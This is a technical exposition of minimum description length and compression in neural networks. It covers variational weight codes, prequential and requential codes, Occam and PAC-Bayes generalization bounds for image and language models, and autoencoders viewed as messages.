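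The mixture and dropout differ by four images out of 10,000, so the two are practically equal. The choice of prior made a much larger difference. With the single Gaussian, the penalised network did worse than the network without a penalty.

The three groups disagree about whether the prior should adapt to the weights. Hinton and van Camp let it adapt, as did Graves in his best network, but Blundell and colleagues found that adapting it made results worse. A prior has few parameters and changes quickly, so it fits the poor early weights and then holds the network near them. Something similar may have happened to Graves's networks with exact weights. When the Gaussian prior adapted fully, it became extremely narrow and the error rate rose to 35.1 per cent.

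### Where such training stands

Sampling now takes much less computation. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, 2024) introduced an optimizer called IVON and found that it consistently matched or outperformed Adam, a standard optimizer, with nearly the same amount of computation. They trained image networks and GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, from random starting weights.

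*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) lists the steps of IVON. It draws noisy weights as Bayes by Backprop does, but keeps a running estimate of each weight's average curvature per example and calculates the noise level directly from it:

σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

Here h is the curvature per example, δ is the strength of weight decay and λ is the number of training examples. The formula gives the balance point derived above, with λδ in place of 1/σ_p². IVON also divides each update to the mean by h + δ, so a weight moves further in a flat direction than in a sharp one.

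Researchers now use these methods largely to measure how uncertain a network is, by comparing predictions made with several samples of its weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON in this way. Bayes by Backprop also still appears in teaching material such as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), which presents it with a two-Gaussian prior and notes that it doubles the number of parameters, since each weight needs a mean and a variance.

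The method has been less successful at its original aim of improving generalization. Shaw and colleagues wrote in 2025 that network compression methods, including this one, had not yet produced MDL penalties that reliably do so, although they had helped researchers prove tighter guarantees and had inspired efficient ways to adapt large models.

### Codes that never send the weights

One possible reason is that the KL term is a poor measure of what a network has learned. Blier and Ollivier tested this by comparing different codes for the same kind of message. Bayes by Backprop minimises the length of their variational code.

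The prequential code sends only labels. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a network design, a training procedure and the random numbers it will use, and then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first few labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each if there are ten classes.
2. Both train the network on the labels that Bob now has, and get identical weights.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels with the trained network's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
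4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out.

The length of the message is

t₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(next block | network trained on all earlier blocks)

where K is the number of classes and t₁ the size of the first block. Bob can train the final network himself at the end, so he has both the labels and the model, although Alice never described a weight. Blier and Ollivier doubled the amount of data at each step, so they had to retrain only about a dozen times.

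They measured how many bits it takes to send the 60,000 training labels of MNIST and the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Code | MNIST, thousand bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousand bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Every weight sent at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
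| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code was long even though its training minimises that length. The prequential message was about a sixth as long on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. One of their tables gives slightly different values for the variational networks, including 22.2 thousand bits on MNIST, but the ranking is the same.

Blier and Ollivier suggest several causes. Training may not find the best means and noise levels, and independent Gaussians may approximate the ideal posterior poorly. Even the ideal posterior might give a longer message than the prequential code. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results, although they did not try the mixture that helped Blundell and colleagues. The networks also differed. The best variational results came from small networks, while the best prequential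 ones came from deep networks trained with dropout and, on CIFAR-10, with altered copies of the images.

The variational KL penalty prevents memorisation. A network with three layers of 200 units can memorise random labels on MNIST under ordinary training. When Blier and Ollivier trained it with this penalty, the weights kept no information about the random labels, and the message became as long as the uniform code. With the true labels, the message was much shorter than the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights.

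The prequential code is inefficient at the beginning, when a large network trained on a few examples can predict worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Switching to a simpler model for the early blocks reduced the total code length from 45.3 to 34.6 thousand bits. The code can rank training procedures, but it doesn't work as a training penalty because it gives no gradient that would make a particular set of weights simpler.

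### Separating the model from the data

A prequential message encodes the labels and, implicitly, the model. Blier and Ollivier subtract the final network's code length for the same labels from the length of the message, and interpret the difference as the information in the weights. Yang and colleagues call this difference the prequential regret. They prove that, on average, it is at least the description length of the weights under a particular coding prior. That prior is the distribution of weights that the same training procedure would produce over all the labels the inputs might have had.

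The proof requires the network to fit its training labels well without memorising them so strongly that they can be identified from the weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly, so they tested whether the regret predicts overfitting. Across 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap in loss, against 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Part of this correlation is to be expected, because a prequential code consists of losses on examples the network has not yet trained on.

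Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new data instead:

EDL = prequential code length − n × (test loss of the final network)

Here n is the number of training examples and EDL stands for excess description length. The prequential length is measured on the first pass through the data, but training may continue for many more. Suppose 1,000 labels take 600 bits on the first pass, and the final network needs 0.1 bits per training label and 0.3 bits per new label. The regret is 600 − 100 = 500 bits, but the EDL is 600 − 300 = 300 bits. The 200-bit difference is n times the generalization gap, so EDL excludes what the network learned only about the training examples.

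Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Alice and Bob both start with the existing model, so its weights don't need to be sent and EDL measures only new learning. Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has, which should take few bits, from teaching it a new one. They predict that as data are added, EDL per example falls steadily if the model already has the ability, but may rise at first if the ability is new, because a new skill can depend on several pieces that are useful only together.

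They prove that EDL is not negative on average if training never increases the expected loss on new data. For random yes-or-no labels, EDL should be zero, because each label takes one bit both on the first pass and in the test. A network that memorises random labels and becomes confident needs more than one bit per new label, so its EDL is negative. This happens in practice when training runs too long.

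One of their claims about single labels is wrong as stated. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits of information, but it also takes 10 bits to send. They also state that the mutual information between label and rule can exceed the label's entropy. This is impossible because knowing the rule cannot save more bits on a label than the label takes to send.

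The theory comes with only a preview of the experiments, which used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning only a small set of parameters began to fail at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for abilities the model already had, and above 1 bit for new ones. The values depend on the training algorithm, so models can be compared only when they are trained with the same one. EDL also does not measure whether a model improved by understanding a task or by exploiting a superficial pattern.

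### An exact code without gradients

Abudy and colleagues kept an explicit code for the weights but did not use gradient descent. Their code writes each weight as a fraction, with a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator, and also describes the number of units, their types and their connections. They minimised the total length of a two-part code consisting of this description and the encoded training data.

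They tested the score on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Two require equal numbers of each letter, in order, such as aaabbb or aaabbbccc. Dyck-1 consists of matched parentheses, and Dyck-2 adds square brackets. The fifth contains nested additions, and the sixth contains simple English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". A recurrent network reads each string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol.

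The evolutionary search began with a perfect network for each language, placed among random ones. It repeatedly picked two networks and replaced the worse one with an altered copy of the better, and it could change both the weights and the structure. In the table, the test columns show how much longer the final network's code for test strings is than the best possible code:

| Language | Perfect network, bits | MDL network, bits | Test: MDL | Test: L1 | Test: L2 | Test: no penalty |
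|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

L1 is a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. The value for arithmetic is negative because a finite test set only approximates the language. MDL gave the best test result on every language, and its networks were much smaller than the three largest hand-built ones.

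Abudy and colleagues then fixed the structure and let the search change only the weights. MDL stayed within 0.8 per cent of the best possible code on all six languages. The other methods stayed within 1.3 per cent on the first three, but L2's code was 11.2 per cent too long on Dyck-2 and 39.3 per cent too long on toy English. They also ran gradient descent from perfect networks on the first three languages, without MDL because its score has no gradient. All three versions ended slightly further from the best code, by 5.0 per cent at worst, and both penalties did worse than no penalty on every language.

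Every search began with a perfect network, so these experiments show which solutions are kept under each score, but not whether training would find them. The MDL search sometimes replaced the perfect network with an inexact one. On Dyck-2, it chose a network that was 252 bits shorter than the starting network but took 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, and its predictions were no longer exact. The weights-only search found an exact network of 490 bits, which would have a shorter total code length than the MDL choice with about twenty times as much data. On toy English, even the MDL network gave zero probability to a string that occurs in the test set.

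The comparison with L1 and L2 is also weaker than it looks, because Abudy and colleagues set the strength of both penalties to 1 in the gradient descent runs. Practitioners normally tune the strength on held-out data, as Hinton and van Camp had to do to get a good result from weight decay.

A problem with the fraction code is that it counts digits that don't affect predictions. On Dyck-1, gradient descent without a penalty lengthened the description of the weights from 148 bits to 4,876, while the length of the test code rose only from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent above the best. A code based on noisy weights would ignore most of those digits.

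The networks are also tiny. The largest perfect one takes 967 bits, about as much as 30 ordinary 32-bit weights, yet each search ran for up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for a smooth approximation to their score that gradient descent could minimise. Shaw and colleagues' trainable objective for Transformers is one attempt at this.

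## Why a short weight code limits overfitting

A short rule is unlikely to fit many labels by luck, and probability theory can turn this idea into a numerical guarantee. The guarantee holds however Alice found the rule, so it also covers neural networks trained by gradient descent.

### The Occam bound

Suppose someone writes down a rule h before seeing any data. Its true error R(h) is the chance that it mislabels a new example, and its training error R̂(h) is the fraction of the n training examples it gets wrong. If the examples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error comes out much lower than the true error:

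P[R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 examples, a rule that is wrong 15 per cent of the time has at most a 0.7 per cent chance of a training error of 10 per cent or less.

Alice does not choose her rule in advance, however. She picks it because it did well on these examples, and if she tries 1,000 rules that are all this bad, up to seven of them can be expected to pass by luck. The proof therefore has to cover every rule she might have picked. It uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Each rule gets its own tolerance ε(h), chosen so that its chance of failure shrinks with its code length L(h):

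exp(−2nε²) = δ · 2^−L(h)

By the Kraft inequality the terms 2^−L(h) add up to at most one, so the chance that any rule fails is at most δ. Solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the code satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This holds for all the rules at once, so it holds for the one that training selects. Blumer and colleagues published an early version of this result in *Occam's Razor* (1987).

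For a network with a code of 8,000 bits, 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, L ln 2 is 5,545 and ln(1/δ) is 3. Their sum divided by 120,000 is 0.0462, and the square root is 0.215, so the test error is at most 21.5 percentage points above the training error. Lowering δ to one in a million changes the result only in the fourth decimal place. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples or a code a quarter as long.

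The guarantee is tighter when the network makes no training errors. A rule with true error p gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The same argument then limits the true error to (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, or 0.092 in this example.

For the 1,000 labels of the label game, the 100-bit rule with 10 per cent training errors has a true error of at most 29 per cent. The limit is 37 per cent for the 300-bit rule with 5 per cent training errors, and 59 per cent for the table of labels. The last limit is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information, because it is higher than the error rate of tossing a coin.

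The bound limits only the gap between training and test error, so a rule with a short code can still have high error on both. A long code does not prove overfitting, because a wasteful code can describe a network that generalizes well. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) proves that if a training method overfits on average, the entropy of the networks it produces has a lower limit that depends on the amount of overfitting. No code can describe those networks in fewer bits, on average, than that limit.

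### What the proof assumes

Alice and Bob have to agree on the code before they see the data. If they could agree on a one-digit code for the table of labels after seeing it, the formula would give a gap of at most 4.3 points, while the true gap is 50. Any choice that depends on the data has to go into the message. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) choose the width of their coding prior after training, but from a numbered list fixed beforehand. Naming the 370th width, for example, adds about 12 nats to a code of more than 5,000 nats.

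The bound assumes that the examples are independent. This is reasonable for separately collected photographs, but not for neighbouring words in a text. Whole documents are closer to independent, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. They instead bound a narrower quantity, based on the expected loss at each position in the training text if the next token (a word or word fragment) were drawn again after the same preceding text. Their guarantee covers new continuations of old contexts, but not new documents. New examples must also come from the same source as the training data for the bound to apply.

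**The bound assumes that the loss has a maximum.** If the loss ranges from 0 to Δ, the bound grows by a factor of Δ. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, but the code length of a label has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct label a probability close to zero. Finzi and colleagues limit the loss by mixing the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing over all V tokens. No token then has a probability below α/V, so the loss never exceeds ln(V/α), which is 13.1 nats for 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1.

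### Noisy weights: the PAC-Bayes bound

The bits-back argument showed that a noisy weight takes only KL(Q‖P) nats to send, and the same saving applies to the guarantee. In 1999 David McAllester proved what researchers now call a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In the version given by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

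E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

The prior P must be fixed before anyone sees the data, but the posterior Q may depend on the data in any way. The guarantee covers a network that draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the KL divergence is −ln P(h), or L(h) ln 2, and the guarantee is almost the same as the Occam bound.

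Achille and Soatto point out a connection to Hinton and van Camp's training objective. Another version of the theorem limits the expected test loss to a constant times

training loss + λ · L_max · KL(Q‖P) / n

where L_max is the largest possible loss on one example and λ is any fixed number above ½. Apart from the weighting of the two terms, this is the length of the two-part message divided by n. Minimising such a message therefore also minimises a guarantee on test loss.

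### Mutual information between data and weights

The PAC-Bayes bound depends on the prior. To find the best one, imagine repeating the training on many datasets S from the same source, and let Q̄ be the average of all the resulting posteriors. For any prior P,

average of KL(Q‖P) = I(S;W) + KL(Q̄‖P)

The last term is zero when P equals Q̄. The shortest possible average code is therefore I(S;W), the mutual information between the dataset and the trained weights W. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

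|expected gap| ≤ √[I(S;W) / 2n]

with I(S;W) in nats. If the weights ignore the data, the mutual information is zero and so is the expected gap. If they store 1,000 random yes-or-no labels and nothing else, it is 693 nats and the limit is 0.59, close to the true gap of 0.5.

This bound is an average over datasets, so it has no δ and does not rule out a large gap on one unlucky dataset. Researchers also cannot calculate it for a real network, because Q̄ requires training on every dataset that the source could have produced. They can instead calculate the KL divergence from a fixed prior, which gives a looser bound.

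### Memorization as a term in the training loss

Achille and Soatto used the information in the weights to explain why ordinary training can overfit. They write θ for the unknown process that generates the data, and w for the weights. The expected training loss then splits into four terms:

H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + E[KL(p(y|x,w) ‖ q(y|x,w))] − I(y;w|x,θ)

The entropy H(y|x,θ) is the loss that would remain even for someone who knew the process exactly. I(θ;y|x,w) is the information about the process that the labels contain but the weights lack. The KL term is the loss from the network's predictions q being worse than the best predictions p that its weights allow. The last term measures memorization, which is the information the weights store about these particular training labels beyond the process that produced them. It is the only term that is subtracted, so a network can reduce its training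 loss by memorizing.

If labels are assigned at random from ten classes, knowing the process that generated them does not help predict them, so the first term is ln 10, or 2.30 nats per label. A network can reach zero training loss only if its weights store 2.30 nats for each label.

Adding the memorization term back to the loss would remove the incentive, but calculating it is at least as hard as fitting the model. Achille and Soatto therefore add a larger quantity, the information in the weights about the whole dataset D:

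training loss + β · I(w;D)

In practice, a KL divergence replaces I(w;D). With β = 1, the resulting loss is the total that Hinton and van Camp minimized. The penalty can separate learning from memorizing because memorized information grows in proportion to the number of examples, while information about the process that generated the data has a fixed limit.

The theory predicts that a network should memorize random labels if β is below 1 but not if β is above 1, however large the dataset. Storing one label reduces the loss by 2.30 nats and increases the penalty by β × 2.30 nats.

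Achille and Soatto tested this with a small version of AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. At every dataset size, the network switched sharply near β = 1 from memorizing the labels to underfitting (failing to fit even the training data). Two other network designs trained on 10,000 random labels also switched sharply, but somewhat before β = 1. An early switch is expected because the KL divergence overestimates the information. In a related test, the measured information rose by about 3 nats for each random label instead of 2.30. If a label takes 3 nats to store, memorizing it no longer lowers the total loss once β reaches 2.30/3, or about 0.77.

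With the true labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, since one stored regularity helps to predict many labels. Varying β also produced the classic curve in which test error first falls and then rises as the model becomes more complex. When more weights were added instead, test error levelled off rather than rising.

The experiment supports the predicted trade-off, but it does not guarantee a limit on any network's test error. Achille and Soatto's prior gives no absolute code length, and they acknowledge that this makes the PAC-Bayes bound vacuous. They also prove that less information in the weights means less information in the encodings, under assumptions best discussed with the encodings.

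### Singular learning theory

The learning coefficient λ, which Urdshals and colleagues used to calculate a network's code length, also predicts how well the network generalizes. In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, where λ originates, a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior has an expected excess loss on new data of about λ/n after n examples. The two-weight network from the rescaling example has λ = ½, so its expected excess loss after 1,000 examples is about 0.0005 nats per prediction.

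Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument for how coarsely one can round the weights. If rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, a network with d weights needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. A small λ therefore predicts both a network that compresses well and a small generalization error. These results are less general than the Occam bound in one respect, because they hold only as the number of examples grows and Watanabe's covers the Bayesian average, not a single network found by gradient descent. The Occam bound holds for any number of examples, but it is far looser.

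### Bounds for image classifiers

In 2002 Langford and Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 result a milestone because it was the first non-vacuous bound for deep networks. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the mean and noise level of every weight to minimise the bound.

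They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of on zero. Those weights do not depend on the data, so Bob can generate them himself from an agreed random seed. Alice then only has to describe how far training moved each weight.

| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | KL, nats | Bound on error | Test error, noisy network | Test error, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
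| One of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Two of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 135.2% | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The smaller network's code is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. A network with five times as many weights had a code only two-thirds longer. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the theorem that gives a tighter bound when the training error is low. Their bound for the smaller network was 16.1 per cent, while the square-root formula above would have given about 24 per cent.

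The bounds are still about five times the true error, and testing on held-out images gives a limit of about 3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues explain that such bounds are meant to test whether a property, such as compressibility, is relevant to generalization, not to measure a network's error.

Zhou and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used standard compression software, which deletes many weights and rounds the rest to a short list of values, and applied the Occam bound to the compressed file. Adding noise to the remaining weights saved further bits. To limit the gap to 50 percentage points, the bound requires a code of about 115 kilobytes, while typical ImageNet networks take up many megabytes. Zhou and colleagues guaranteed an error below 96.5 per cent, barely better than the 99.9 per cent of random guessing,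 but this was the first non-vacuous guarantee for ImageNet.

Lotfi and colleagues made the codes shorter by restricting training from the start. They write the D weights of the network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of only d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Bob can generate θ₀ and P from a seed, so Alice sends only w. She rounds its entries to k values that are learned during training and gives common values shorter strings. The length is at most

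⌈d · H⌉ + k · (16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where H is the entropy of the rounded values. With d = 1,000, k = 8 and an entropy of 2 bits, the code takes 2,210 bits, whatever the size of the network. Harder tasks need a larger d, so the code length adapts to the task.

| Upper limit on test error | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
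| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed before the data | 11.6% | 32.8% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on some of the data | 1.4% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| Random guessing | 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bounds in the third row are much lower, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they explain less. Each comes from training a prior on part of the training set and calculating the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing the prior network on the remaining examples gives a guarantee about as good, so the bound is essentially a held-out test.

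When the prior is fixed before seeing the data, the bounds change with factors known to affect generalization. Shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 images makes the networks harder to compress and worsens the bound. Starting from a network trained on another dataset improves the bound. For rotated digits, using a network designed to treat rotated images alike also improves it.

### Bounds for language models

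The first non-vacuous bounds for language models counted each document as one example and applied to models compressed more than a hundredfold. Finzi and colleagues say this much compression cripples performance. If each token counts as an example, milder compression is enough. Let C be the length of the weight code in nats divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a tiny term for δ. A model trained to use computation most efficiently has about 20 training tokens per weight, so C is about 1/9 at 3 bits per weight.

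Earlier token-level bounds grew with √C. Finzi and colleagues proved a version in which the largest term grows with C itself, by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. With 50,000 possible tokens and C = 1/9, this reduces the main term from about 2.6 nats to 1.2. The complete guarantee for this typical case is a gap of about 1.8 nats per token:

| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
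|---|---|
| Length of the weight code | 1.2 |
| Smoothing the predictions | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. Finzi and colleagues then calculated the bounds for the Pythia models, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The bounds improved with model size, because larger models had a lower training loss and rounding degraded them less. Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding method failed on it.

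At a fixed number of bits per weight, C cannot fall as models grow. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, remove this limit with a code based on training data that the model itself generates:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained model, the student, and the same random seed. Alice also has a teacher, a second model that she trains on real data.
2. The student generates a long numbered list of possible training batches. Bob can generate the same list from the seed.
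3. Alice chooses a batch by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's distribution, and sends its number. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
4. Both train their copies of the student on that batch, and the process repeats.

The messages are short because the student's distribution stays close to the teacher's, and their length does not depend on the number of weights. A prequential code must transmit the training data, including its randomness, while this code describes only how the two distributions differ. Larger models reached the same loss with fewer bits.

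Qiu and colleagues used the code to compute bounds for models with up to a billion weights, and their guarantees were better than a 4-bit code could give even if rounding caused no loss. On web text split into single characters, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats per character for a model with 247 million weights. By their formula, a gap this small requires a code that takes less than about half a bit per weight. The bound also reflected overfitting when they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass.

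Sending the messages would take far too long, because Alice would have to search through about 2^KL candidates for each batch. Qiu and colleagues just calculate the messages' length, which is enough for the proof because the union bound requires only that the code exists. The code also never gets shorter, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this approach further, to models trained by trial and error on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

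### Guarantees for a copy of the network

A common objection is that these bounds often apply to a modified copy rather than the network people use. Dziugaite and Roy prove bounds for a noisy version of the trained network, Zhou and colleagues for a compressed one, Finzi and colleagues for a rounded and smoothed one, and Qiu and colleagues for a student network. The original network might store memorized labels in the digits that rounding removes, so the copy could generalize well even if the original did not.

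One reply is that the copies behave much like the originals. In Finzi and colleagues' typical case, rounding raises the training loss by only about 0.1 nats. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments with true labels, the original network lies well inside the region that the noise covers. Both facts make it less likely that the original behaves very differently from its copies on new data, but they do not rule it out, because a small difference in training loss can come with a larger difference on other data.

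Another option is to bound the difference between the two networks. If the copy has an error of at most 20 per cent and the original disagrees with it on 3 per cent of new inputs, the original's error is at most 23 per cent. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a language model by adding the measured difference in loss between the model and a simplified version to the simplified version's guarantee. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also certifies a network through a substitute.

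The difference between the original and the copy has to be measured on data the original was not trained on. If those data have labels, one can test the original directly, without the copy. Measuring the difference requires only inputs, so the method is most useful when labels are scarce. It can also show that a network with a short code can reproduce most of what the original does on new inputs.

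Other researchers avoid using a modified copy of the network. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) uses compressibility to derive a bound for the original network, and Than and Phan obtained non-vacuous bounds without modifying the trained network.

Qiu and colleagues reply that developers increasingly train language models on text generated by other models, so a student can itself be the model people use. Their code exactly describes a student trained by their procedure. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the code describes only an approximate copy, which they list as an open problem.

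## How many bits an input's encoding takes

A network with a short weight code can still pass a great deal of detail about each input from its encoder to its decoder. The encoding description length measures that detail. Suppose Bob has the decoder but cannot see the input x, and Alice wants to send him its encoding. The encoder adds noise, so x produces a distribution p(z|x) instead of a single vector. If Alice and Bob agree on a coding prior r(z) beforehand, the encoding of x costs

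KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

The formula for the code length of a noisy weight also gives the code length of an input's encoding, but Alice has to send a new encoding for every input. An encoding that consists of a single Gaussian number with mean 2 and variance 0.25, under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, takes ln 2 + (0.25 + 4 − 1)/2, or 2.32 nats. At that length, the encodings of 50,000 training inputs take about 116,000 nats. The weights of Dziugaite and Roy's smaller digit classifier took 5,144 nats, sent once, which is about the length of 2,200 such encodings.

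### An autoencoder as a message

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an encoding. Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, from the early 1990s, treats it as a way to send data. Alice must send Bob a set of images exactly. For each image she sends the encoding, and Bob runs the decoder on it to get an approximate copy. She then sends the reconstruction errors, the differences between the copy and the original, and Bob adds them to his copy to recover the original.

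Two older methods fit this description if one leaves some of the bits out of the count. Principal components analysis limits the encoding to m numbers but ignores how many digits each number needs. Vector quantization allows only one of m hidden units to be active, so the encoding takes at most log₂ m bits.

Hinton and Zemel counted both the encoding and the errors. Let πᵢ be the prior probability of encoding i, and Rᵢ the code length of the errors that remain if Alice uses it. The total is

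Eᵢ = −ln πᵢ + Rᵢ

which they call the energy of the encoding. With a Gaussian code for the errors, Rᵢ is a constant plus the squared error divided by 2σ², as in the message that led to weight decay.

Alice could always choose the encoding with the lowest energy, but the bits-back argument gives her something better. If two encodings of an image both take 10 bits, one bit of her second message can decide between them. Bob recovers that bit later, so the image costs only 9. In general, if Alice picks encoding i with probability pᵢ, the net cost is

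F = Σ pᵢEᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Physicists call a quantity of this form, average energy minus entropy, the Helmholtz free energy. It is lowest when

pᵢ = e^(−Eᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−Eⱼ)

If the two encodings take 10 and 12 bits, this rule picks the 10-bit encoding 80 per cent of the time. The average energy is 10.4 bits and Bob recovers 0.72 bits, so the image takes 9.68 bits, slightly less than with the shorter encoding alone.

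Separating the errors from the prior turns the free energy into

F = Σ pᵢRᵢ + KL(p‖π)

The second term is the encoding description length. Variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced about two decades later, minimise the same quantity with Gaussian encodings.

### Many encodings from few units

The ideal probabilities are hard to compute when an encoding combines several choices. With d groups of m units and one active unit in each group, there are m^d possible encodings. Hinton and Zemel let the encoder choose independently in each group. The message is then longer than the ideal one by the KL divergence from the ideal probabilities to the ones Alice uses. Training can still minimise the message length, which pushes her probabilities toward the ideal ones.

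One test used 200 small images of smooth curves, each with 96 pixels but determined by only five numbers. Four groups of six units can form 1,296 encodings. On new images, they took about 7 bits for the encoding and 18 for the errors. A single group of 24 units, which can form only 24 encodings, took 4 bits for the encoding and 36 for the errors. The four groups therefore used about 3 more bits on the encoding but 18 fewer on the errors.

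Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, added a task whose ideal code length is easy to calculate. Each input had two halves, and each half was one of 13 patterns. This gave 169 possible inputs, so a perfect code would take log₂ 169 = 7.4 bits. A network with two groups of 15 units learned to use one group for each half, leaving two units in each group idle. Its total description length almost equalled the ideal. It also reconstructed without error a combination of patterns that was missing from the training set.

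Early in training, the encodings are still unrelated to the inputs, so the total description is shortest when the network gives every input nearly the same distribution and sends almost everything as errors. Hinton and van Camp had seen a similar failure with weights, when the full penalty removed all information from them before the network had learned anything. In the autoencoder, the encodings became more distinct once they captured regularities that saved more bits on the errors than the encodings took.

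### The full message has three parts

Bob cannot decode anything without the decoder's weights. For n inputs, the whole message is

KL(Q(w)‖P(w)) + Σᵢ KL(p(z|xᵢ)‖r(z)) + Σᵢ E[−ln q(xᵢ|z)]

where q(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the input x. Alice sends the weights once and the encodings and errors n times.

Hinton and Zemel list all three parts. They say that the description length of the weights is generally very important in MDL, but they ignore it by assuming so much data that it becomes negligible. Their curve experiment is far from that limit, with about 2,300 decoder weights for 200 images. If each weight took half a bit, as in Graves's speech network, the weights would add about 6 bits to the 25 that each image took. This would not change the comparison with the single group of 24 units, because that network has the same number of decoder weights.

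The message need not include the encoder's weights. Bob needs the encoder only to recover his random bits, and once he has every image, he can obtain the encoder by repeating the training, as he did with the noisy weights. Hinton and Zemel conclude that only the decoder's weights need to be simple.

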